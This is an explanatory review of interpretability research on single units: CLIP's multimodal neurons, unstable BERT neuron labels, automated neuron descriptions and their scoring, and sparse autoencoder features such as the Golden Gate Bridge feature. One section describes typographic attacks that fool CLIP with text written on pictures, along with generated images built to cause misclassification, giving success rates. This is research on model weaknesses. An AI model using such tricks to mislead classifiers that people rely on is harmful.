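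Electrical stimulation tests whether activating cells changes what a person or animal perceives or does, not whether the brain needs those cells. It is the counterpart of holding the sentiment neuron at 1. Current from an ordinary electrode also spreads to many cells and to fibres passing nearby. Stimulation near the Putin cell could activate the Taj Mahal cell as well, so if the person reported seeing or remembering Putin, researchers could not tell which cell was responsible. In a monkey face patch where nearly all cells prefer faces, stimulation can test whether the patch as a whole, though not any single cell, affects the perception of faces, if researchers compare it with equal stimulation just outside the patch.

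## Spider-Man and Halle Berry neurons in CLIP

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported artificial neurons that, like some human concept cells, respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and writing. They found them in CLIP, a system OpenAI had announced two months earlier. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, v, and the other does the same for a piece of text, t. The training data were pictures from the internet with their captions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, explain that training adjusts both networks to raise the similarity between a picture and its own caption:

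similarity = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each category, such as "A photo of a dog," and choosing the category with the most similar phrase.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, concentrating on a mid-sized model with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. The Halle Berry neuron is a human cell, which OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, compares with a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP. The paper does not describe a Halle Berry neuron in CLIP.

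### The Spider-Man neuron and its neighbours

The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". It also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons, and other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. A face neuron in the older network InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

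Other neurons in CLIP respond to Lady Gaga, *Star Wars* or the colour yellow. The yellow neuron also responds to pictures of the words "banana" and "lemon". Another neuron responds to paintings of Jesus, to crosses and to his written name. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but a neuron for *Friends* responds to her.

Most of these labels rest on three kinds of evidence: the pictures in a large collection that activate a neuron most, the English words that activate it most when shown as pictures, and optimised images. A single optimised image describes such a neuron poorly, because the search may mix several kinds of picture or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore made separate images for themes, or "facets", such as faces, text, logos and architecture. For each facet, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish pictures of that theme from ordinary pictures,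 using activations from an earlier layer. They then searched for the picture x that maximises

f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of earlier activations, f turns that list into the neuron's activation, and w holds the classifier's weights. ∇f(g(x)) lists how much a small rise in each earlier activation would raise the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The first term is the usual one, and the second rewards features of the chosen theme to the extent that they also raise the neuron's activation.

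The method pushes every image in the face facet towards a face, so the presence of a face is weak evidence about what the neuron detects. Whose face it is, or what expression it has, is more useful evidence.

Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 neurons by hand. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), found that 18% responded to several unrelated things, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. They also write that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but they base this on experience and give no measurements.

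### What weaker activations reveal

For three neurons, Goh and colleagues looked at more than the pictures that produced the strongest responses. They divided the range from lowest to highest activation into equal steps and collected a fixed number of pictures for each step. They had to check millions of pictures to fill the most extreme steps. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

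| Neuron | Strong activation | Weaker activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Trump, in photographs, caricatures and effigies | Associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon | Rainbow flags, Martin Luther King Jr., Eminem, the game Fortnite |
| "East Africa" | Flags, country names, maps, television networks | Mostly people's ethnicity | The British flag, the Tesla logo, weapons |
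| "Mental illness" | Words such as "depression" and "therapy" | Sad or stressed faces, drugs | Sport, exercise, music events |

Among about 650 labelled pictures, more than 90% of those that gave the Trump neuron an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The researchers were surprised that pictures about black and gay rights produced strong negative values, but they had only four such pictures. They therefore took the top ten image search results for "black rights" and the top ten for "gay rights", without checking the activations first. These pictures also reliably produced negative values, of roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations.

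The Africa neuron shows how the strongest responses can mislead. It responds most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations are much more common and are mostly responses to people's apparent ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that ethnicity is weaker evidence of a region than a flag is, but flags are rare and ethnicity is visible in almost any picture of a person. The name "East Africa" is also doubtful, since the country name that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa.

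*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports a similar pattern in language models. Even neurons that respond strongly to one concept also respond to others, and the activations for different concepts tend to fall in ranges with little overlap.

Goh and colleagues acknowledge that sampling the whole range of activations measures precision at each level but not the hit rate, because most pictures have activations near zero. The invented figures below describe a Trump neuron tested on a million pictures, 1,600 of which show Trump.

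| Activation | Pictures | Pictures of Trump | Share showing Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Medium | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Weak | 500,000 | 500 | 0.1% |
| Zero or negative | 494,900 | 10 | 0.002% |

A person who labelled 100 pictures from each level would probably see no Trump pictures at the weak level, although almost a third of all Trump pictures are there. The strong level looks excellent but contains less than 6% of them. A threshold at the bottom of the medium level gives a hit rate of 68% but a precision of only 21%.

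To measure how often a neuron responds to its concept, a researcher has to start with pictures of the concept and record the neuron's activations. Goh and colleagues did this for Trump and ten other people, using image searches for each person "giving a speech at a microphone". The shared phrase is a useful control because it keeps the settings similar. But they kept only clear photographs of faces, so the results do not show how often the neuron misses Trump when he is in a crowd or seen from behind.

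"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" does not report the kind of breakdown for the Spider-Man neuron that it does for the Trump neuron. There is good evidence that the Spider-Man neuron responds to the character in several forms, but how often it misses him and what activates it weakly are much less certain than for the Trump neuron.

### How close the likeness to concept cells is

Several CLIP neurons most resemble the human Halle Berry cell in responding to their subjects in photographs, drawings and writing. But the human cell did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to real spiders, which suggests a broader label, such as "spiders and Spider-Man".

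In both CLIP and the human brain, a unit that responds to one person may also respond to someone related. CLIP's Trump neuron responds more weakly to Pence, and an Obama neuron responds more weakly to Michelle Obama. Similarly, one human cell responded to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. Goh and colleagues think the Trump neuron's weak response helps the network represent Pence, and defenders of distributed codes make the same argument about weak responses in the brain. Researchers could test the idea in CLIP by removing only the weak responses and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising Pence.

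The number of units per concept is harder to compare between the brain and CLIP. Each person a patient knows probably activates a great many cells. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. The same is true of some places. OpenAI notes that CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but its researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. A search for single-concept neurons therefore gives an incomplete list of the concepts a network can use.

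Familiarity seems to matter in CLIP as it does in patients. The people with their own neurons tend to be those who appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model Goh and colleagues examined. They suspect that training data from 2016 instead of 2019 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron, but nobody has trained such a model. Frequency does not fully explain which concepts get neurons, since every model had one for Australia but some had none for the United Kingdom.

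Goh and colleagues avoid the term "grandmother neuron" because these neurons respond to associated things, and they worry that "concept neuron" would lead people to read too much into the neurons. They instead compare the neurons to topic features, which respond to things that tend to come up together in text.

### A picture network that can read

A response to a written name is weaker evidence of an abstract concept in a CLIP neuron than in a human neuron. Many pictures online contain writing, and their captions often repeat it or describe the same subject. The word "spider" in a picture and a photograph of a spider therefore both help CLIP find the right caption. A neuron could learn to respond to both as two separate visual patterns because they predict similar captions.

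People and CLIP both learn written names by association, but the patients read the names with visual systems that had learned from far more than captioned pictures. CLIP's training directly rewards it for treating a written word and a matching picture alike, so a neuron that responds to both is roughly what one would expect.

Some CLIP neurons do seem to depend on spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. A neuron for angels also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that two concepts may share a neuron because their names look alike, though they do not rule out coincidence. Cammarata, one of those colleagues, has since argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks mostly do not pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily.

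Spelling also affects how the network as a whole represents words. When Goh and colleagues showed it an image of the word "France", the words with the most similar activations included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", "Les" and "Des". But a neuron for positive feelings responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias" despite their different spellings. The researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, although such scripts did activate neurons for the regions that use them.

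Writing can also contaminate the other tests. A comic cover usually has its title printed on it, and a campaign hat has a slogan. A neuron that seems to recognise a drawing of Spider-Man might be responding partly to the title. To separate the two, a researcher would cover all the writing in the photographs and drawings. Tests with written words would need their own controls, such as "cider", which looks like "spider" but means something else, and "arachnid", which looks different but has a related meaning. The response to "Peter Parker", Spider-Man's secret identity, is helpful here because the name looks nothing like "spider".

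### Fooling CLIP with written words

Alec Radford, who had earlier worked on the sentiment neuron, noticed that CLIP was using text in pictures to classify them. He proposed testing this by adding misleading words to pictures, which the researchers call a "typographic attack". When "iPod" was written eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. Adding the word "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua lowered the score for "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised the score for "pizza" to 83.7%.

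Goh and colleagues then measured how often such attacks work by testing each one on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's first choice to the intended category.

| Intended category | Added text | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
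| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The text hides part of the photograph, which could cause mistakes but would not explain why they go to the intended category. Those mistakes are strong causal evidence that written words and pictured objects feed into the same decision. The researchers searched for words that worked well, so the rates are not typical of all words.

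The researchers found some of the attacks by looking at individual neurons. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to "price", "cheap" and "$", which gave them the idea for the last attack in the table. The neuron's label therefore let them predict something new about the network's behaviour, which is better evidence for the label than its fit to the pictures they started with.

But adding text changes the activations of many neurons, so the attack does not prove that this neuron caused the mistake. A researcher could test whether it did by adding the text while holding the neuron at its value for the original photograph. If the attack then failed, the neuron would be necessary for it. Doing the same with other text-sensitive neurons would show whether the effect is specific to this one.

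Goh and colleagues intervened directly on some neurons that seemed to contribute to emotion words. When they showed CLIP a blank image and raised the activation of one of these neurons, the image's score for the corresponding word went up. This shows that the neuron can influence the choice of caption, but not that it is necessary for CLIP to recognise the emotion.

### What a neuron contributes to the output

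Deleting a CLIP neuron often reveals little because others back it up, so Gandelsman and colleagues instead measured what each neuron adds to CLIP's final description of a picture. They used a different kind of CLIP model, which divides a picture into patches and uses attention layers to pass information between them. Neurons in this model add very little to the output directly, and most of what they contribute passes through later attention layers:

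contribution = sum of (p × a) × d

Here p is the neuron's activation at one patch, a is the weight that a later attention unit gives to that patch, and d is a fixed direction for that neuron and attention unit. The sum covers all patches and all later attention units.

This measure picks up effects that ordinary deletion misses. When the researchers replaced all the activations in one layer with their averages, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they averaged out only the contributions that pass through later attention layers, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the difference to other parts of the network compensating when all the activations are replaced.

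The researchers found that a neuron's contribution is significant for fewer than 2% of pictures, but this selectivity doesn't show that the neuron detects a single concept, because the contributions often combine unrelated things. CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, so the researchers could describe each neuron's typical contribution as a weighted mixture of phrases. One neuron's phrases were mostly about snow and winter, while another's included a stretch limousine, a pinstripe suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. The researchers needed about 128 phrases per neuron to bring the model close to its original accuracy, so the top few phrases leave out much of what a neuron contributes.

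They also tested whether these mixtures affect CLIP's decisions. To make CLIP mistake dogs for deer, they looked for words linked to deer through shared neurons, then generated pictures of dogs with the things those words describe. On average, about 23% of the pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of categories, the success rate was only 5% to 8%, but always higher than with random neurons.

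Goh and colleagues' estimate that 76% of neurons are interpretable could still hold despite these results, because the two teams studied different models and layers. But the results show that a neuron can be highly selective, in that it is important for few pictures, without being selective for one concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, likewise judge neurons in language models by what they contribute as well as by what activates them.

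### Pictures and sounds in language models

CLIP learned from images and text together, which leaves open whether similar neurons can form without such training. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a language model trained only on text. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), they kept the model's weights fixed and connected it to a separate image network through a single linear layer. The combined system produced text from images.

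Researchers found neurons in the deeper layers of the language model that respond to particular visual concepts and help turn them into words. Changing these neurons affected the captions. Since the language model's weights never changed, its neurons must have been linked to words before it received any pictures. This avoids part of the problem with CLIP, although the connecting layer still had to learn to translate pictures into a form the language model could use.

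Neuron Lens, a database released in October 2026, lists thousands of neurons in Google's Gemma 4 12B that its creators say respond to one concept across text, images and sound. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes the model as "encoder-free", meaning that it does not rely on separate networks to process images or sound first. The same neurons can therefore take part in processing all three, so neurons that respond across them are less surprising than they would be in a system made of separate parts.

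Running the same search on random mixtures of neurons would show how many of these matches to expect by chance. Recorded speech can also cause the same problem as written text. If a neuron responds to the written word "dog", a picture with "dog" printed on it, and a recording of someone saying "dog", it may only be detecting the word. A photograph of a dog with no writing in it and a recording of barking would be a much better test.

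## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Most labels for CLIP's neurons come from the inputs that activate each neuron most, and those depend on the researchers' dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a different dataset can suggest a completely different label. They studied BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number in the last layer as a neuron's activation and read the ten sentences that activated that neuron most.

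Neuron 221 seemed easy to label within each dataset, but the label changed from one dataset to the next. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about what particular songs mean. Among 58,645 Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, they were about a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

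To see how common this was, the researchers prepared sets of ten sentences from these collections and a second sample of Wikipedia. Two people judged whether each set had a pattern, without knowing whether its sentences had high activations or were chosen at random.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
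| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Most of the patterns were real, since random sets rarely had one. But a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections, and random mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons. The second result is not very surprising, because these neurons are in a part of BERT where Elhage and colleagues would not expect single coordinates to be special. We can therefore conclude little from it about neurons in other parts of a language model.

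### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's representation of a sentence which collection it came from, so the kinds of sentence that activate the neuron most differ between collections.

The second explains why the top sentences share a pattern at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. The researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference supports the explanation, but both values are so low that clustering may be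 only part of the reason.

The third is that people see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

Some neurons did have a stable relationship to particular words. Within one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For about 1.6% of pairs, the frequency changed in the same direction in all four collections, which is far more than expected by chance. But these were mostly common words such as "can" and "is", which a reader would be unlikely to notice in a list of ten sentences.

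### What the top ten leave out

Ten sentences can reveal little about what a unit responds to, as a hypothetical example shows. The unit responds to three kinds of sentence, and researchers test it on 100,000 sentences from a cooking site and 100,000 from a news site.

| Kind of sentence | Activation | Cooking site | News site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about bread | 9 | 40 | 0 |
| Reports of oil prices | 8 | 0 | 60 |
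| Sentences that give a temperature | 6 | 3,000 | 900 |
| Everything else | 0 | 96,960 | 99,040 |

On both sites, the unit responds most often to temperatures, but neither top ten includes one. The top ten on the cooking site are all questions about bread, so the unit looks like a bread detector there, although bread accounts for only 40 of its 3,040 responses (1.3%). On the news site, it looks like an oil price detector, although oil prices account for only 60 of its 960 responses (6%).

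### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

People cannot read example sentences for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. They described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

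1. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 text excerpts, while a program records the neuron's activation at each token (a word or part of a word).
2. GPT-4 reads the 20 excerpts that activated the neuron most, along with the activations, and writes a short description.
3. GPT-4 receives only the description and some excerpts, and predicts the activation at each token. Researchers call this simulation.
4. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

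The score is the correlation between the two:

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here, a is the real activation at a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0. Scoring usually used five excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones.

The average score was only about 0.15. The score is a correlation, so its square gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is about 2%. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, states that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Still, more than 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8.

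Part of the problem may be the neurons, since a short description cannot cover a neuron that responds to several unrelated things or one whose concept has no name. GPT-4 also contributed, because it was worse than people at writing descriptions and at simulating activations from them. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models.

Bills and colleagues searched one layer for mixtures of neurons that were easier to describe, to see how much of the low scores was due to the neurons and how much to GPT-4. These mixtures scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's single neurons, so GPT-4 could describe and simulate some mixtures well. But the comparison favors the mixtures, because the search adjusted them to raise this score.

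### Testing the best descriptions

A description with a high score can still be seriously wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description.

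The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and 50% of what activated them fit those descriptions. The first figure is the hit rate and the second is the precision, although Huang and colleagues call them precision and recall, respectively. A neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. When the researchers paired neurons with random descriptions, almost nothing matched, so the original descriptions did contain information about the neurons.

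The researchers counted any activation above zero as a response. A higher threshold might have improved the precision, but it could only have lowered the hit rate.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the descriptions suggested. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, which cover 27% of the descriptions. Neurons with the best-scoring relevant descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons in every case except numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect.

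No single neuron changed the model's answer in any of these tests. This is weak evidence against a description, because other neurons can compensate for the one that changes. The comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence against it, since compensation should weaken the effect of both groups.

### Random texts and near misses

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts reveals the error is

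1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Descriptions that are too broad can go undetected in the same way. Bills and colleagues found a "don't stop" neuron and noticed that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too general. Suppose a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't", but its description is just "the word 'stop'". The table shows how well this description separates texts that activate the unit from texts that don't, assuming one random text in a thousand contains "stop". Balanced accuracy is again the average of the hit rate and the share of correct rejections.

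| Texts that do not activate the unit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 100% | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| Half random, half with "stop" but no "don't" | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| All with "stop" but no "don't" | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The same description can be nearly perfect or useless depending on the texts used to test it. Texts with "stop" but no "don't" are near misses, because they resemble what activates the unit but leave out something it needs. Random texts test whether the description has the right general subject, and near misses test whether its details are right. A claim that a unit detects one specific thing needs both tests.

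*AtomEx* (2026), which approximates a classifier's decisions with simple scorecards, measured the same gap for image classifiers. Across 20 categories, the scorecards correctly rejected 96% to 100% of most kinds of pictures that did not belong, but only 65% of pictures from closely related categories. For beagles, where the closely related pictures were mostly of other hounds, they rejected 34%.

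Some measures fail to detect these errors even when the test includes them. Oikarinen and colleagues added incorrect labels to the concepts they had matched to neurons in an image network. Balanced accuracy fell in only 23% of cases, while IoU fell in nearly 100%. When a concept is rare, a description can cover twice as many things as it should and still correctly reject almost everything else.

Researchers can find near misses automatically by looking at what activates similar units. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) proposes testing whether a description distinguishes texts that activate only one unit from texts that activate only its neighbour. In one collection of human-written labels for learned features, 101 features had the label "plural nouns". The label may be accurate for all of them, but it doesn't show how they differ. McCann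 has not yet run the proposed test.

### Better scores since 2023

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, describes all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The system writes 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and keeps the one that scores best. The candidates' scores vary widely. For one neuron, five early candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best was a list of word fragments containing "ab" and similar letters. Choi and colleagues also trained a smaller model to simulate activations, which cut the cost to about five cents per neuron.

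On 100 random neurons, the system's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. With a general-purpose language model as the simulator, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34, so the drop comes entirely from the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that a specially trained simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that a human reader would not see. The human expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the system tried 25.

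Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 excerpts with the highest activations and five random ones, so near misses were probably rare. They report that some neurons with "bible" in their descriptions were active on texts unrelated to the Bible, and they call for a measure that takes precision into account.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write several descriptions per neuron instead of one. Their system splits a first broad description into parts, groups similar parts and revises a description for each group to improve its score. It found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and two or three in two other models. These counts seem to conflict with Cammarata's view that networks mostly do not pack unrelated concepts together, but the system may be splitting one concept into several groups.

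Other projects look for evidence beyond the strongest activations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) derives descriptions from a neuron's weights and gives examples where activation-based descriptions were too general. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses AI to propose and test descriptions of neurons in the monkey visual system.

### Where scores stand now

| Neurons described | Scored by | Average score |
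|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Bills and colleagues | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, general simulator | Choi and colleagues | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained simulator | Choi and colleagues | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four layers | Liu and colleagues | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, four layers | Liu and colleagues | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, four layers | Liu and colleagues | 0.56–0.59 |

Scores have risen since 2023, but the rows differ in model, texts and scoring method, so the table does not show how much the descriptions have improved.

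*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows how much of a score can come from the choice of excerpts. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations scored 0.16 on average. A rule that predicted 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else scored 0.23. GPT-4 was not told which excerpts were the top five, so it could not have used this rule. But the result shows that a simulator can get such a score by recognising the kind of excerpt that activates the neuron, without identifying which words activate it.

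The descriptions still affect the score. Jev, a newer commercial model, scored 0.20 with the original descriptions and 0.02 when Chen swapped them between neurons. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score possible without reading the description.

The score for any one unit may also be unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored learned features in two language models on different random draws of text. The average over all features stayed fairly stable, but a feature's simulation score on one draw barely predicted its score on another. Choi and colleagues, however, found that scores for 100 neurons agreed closely between two sets of excerpts. They took the strongest examples from a far larger body of text, which may explain the difference.

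Even a reliable high score would not show that a neuron responds to only one thing. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though its automated description scored 0.93.

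## Learned features offered as cleaner units than neurons

Bills and colleagues found their easily described mixtures of neurons by searching for high description scores. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a model's activations, looks for useful mixtures without using descriptions. Researchers call these mixtures "features", and since 2023 many have studied them in place of neurons.

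In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explain why they stopped using individual neurons as their unit of analysis. They studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition could explain such neurons, so the team first tried to train models without it by letting very few neurons be active at once, but the neurons still responded to several things.

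A toy case shows why training can give one neuron two meanings. Suppose four equally common cues each call for a different next word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one cue, the network gets that word right but must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two cues, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron that responds to two cues.

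### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns the model's list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature activations. Feature i has its own weights eᵢ and constant cᵢ:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant list b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the average of this loss over many tokens:

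loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero for any one token, and λ sets its strength. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction prevents training from reducing the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK, have no sparsity penalty and keep only the k highest activations.

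### Blinded ratings of features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues focused on an autoencoder that learned 4,096 features from the 512 neurons. One of the team, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without being told which was which, using examples from the whole range of each unit's activations, not just the strongest. The rating took into account how confident Jermyn was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and whether it fitted both the texts that activated the unit and the words the unit made more likely.

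Jermyn rated 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A gap this large is unlikely to be noise, but the only rater belonged to the team and may have recognised features by their sparser activity. An automated test also favoured features. Claude used descriptions of the units to judge which words each one made more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

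One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those with an activation above 5. The feature missed several cases of the common prefix "al-", where another feature for Arabic script responded instead. The neuron that best matched the first feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

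Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One of the active features became well known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

To measure how specific the bridge feature was, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature). The strong activations all fitted the description well. Some weaker ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

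Most activations are weak, however. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, estimates from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations and that the median activation has nothing to do with the bridge. A reader replied that strong activations should count for more because removing weak ones affects the model's predictions less, and Templeton and colleagues make a similar point. This is a good reason to focus on strong activations, but the label is then accurate only above a threshold, which anyone who uses the feature as a detector has to specify.

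There is less evidence on sensitivity, or hit rate. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every example they show, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. These results are good evidence of invariance, but a few sentences that are obviously about the bridge are not enough to measure a hit rate. The online critique proposes searching a large body of text for "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording how often the feature responds.

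Templeton and colleagues also held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label only from what activated the feature, so the experiment tested whether the label also predicted the feature's effect. But ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's natural range, and the result doesn't show that the model needs the feature to recognise the bridge. Two features can both be active on a prompt while only one affects the output, according to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

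Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for errors in computer code more stringently, by including near misses. The feature responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero, so "typos in code" is too narrow a label. When the researchers forced the feature on, the model produced an error message for correct code.

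### Features from models with random weights

Researchers found selective units in untrained vision networks, so learned features also need to be compared with features from untrained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature and used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts were the ones that activated the feature.

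Scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random starting vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the random models did well because a given word always starts from the same vector, even when the weights are random. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for a single word, such as "trainers" or "small", which is easy to describe.

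Features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few words. Such a feature does detect its word, but it reveals little about what the model has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture much more from trained models than from random ones, but they object to using average scores as proof of it. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling their small model's weights. They also found many features for single words, and could make little sense of the rest.

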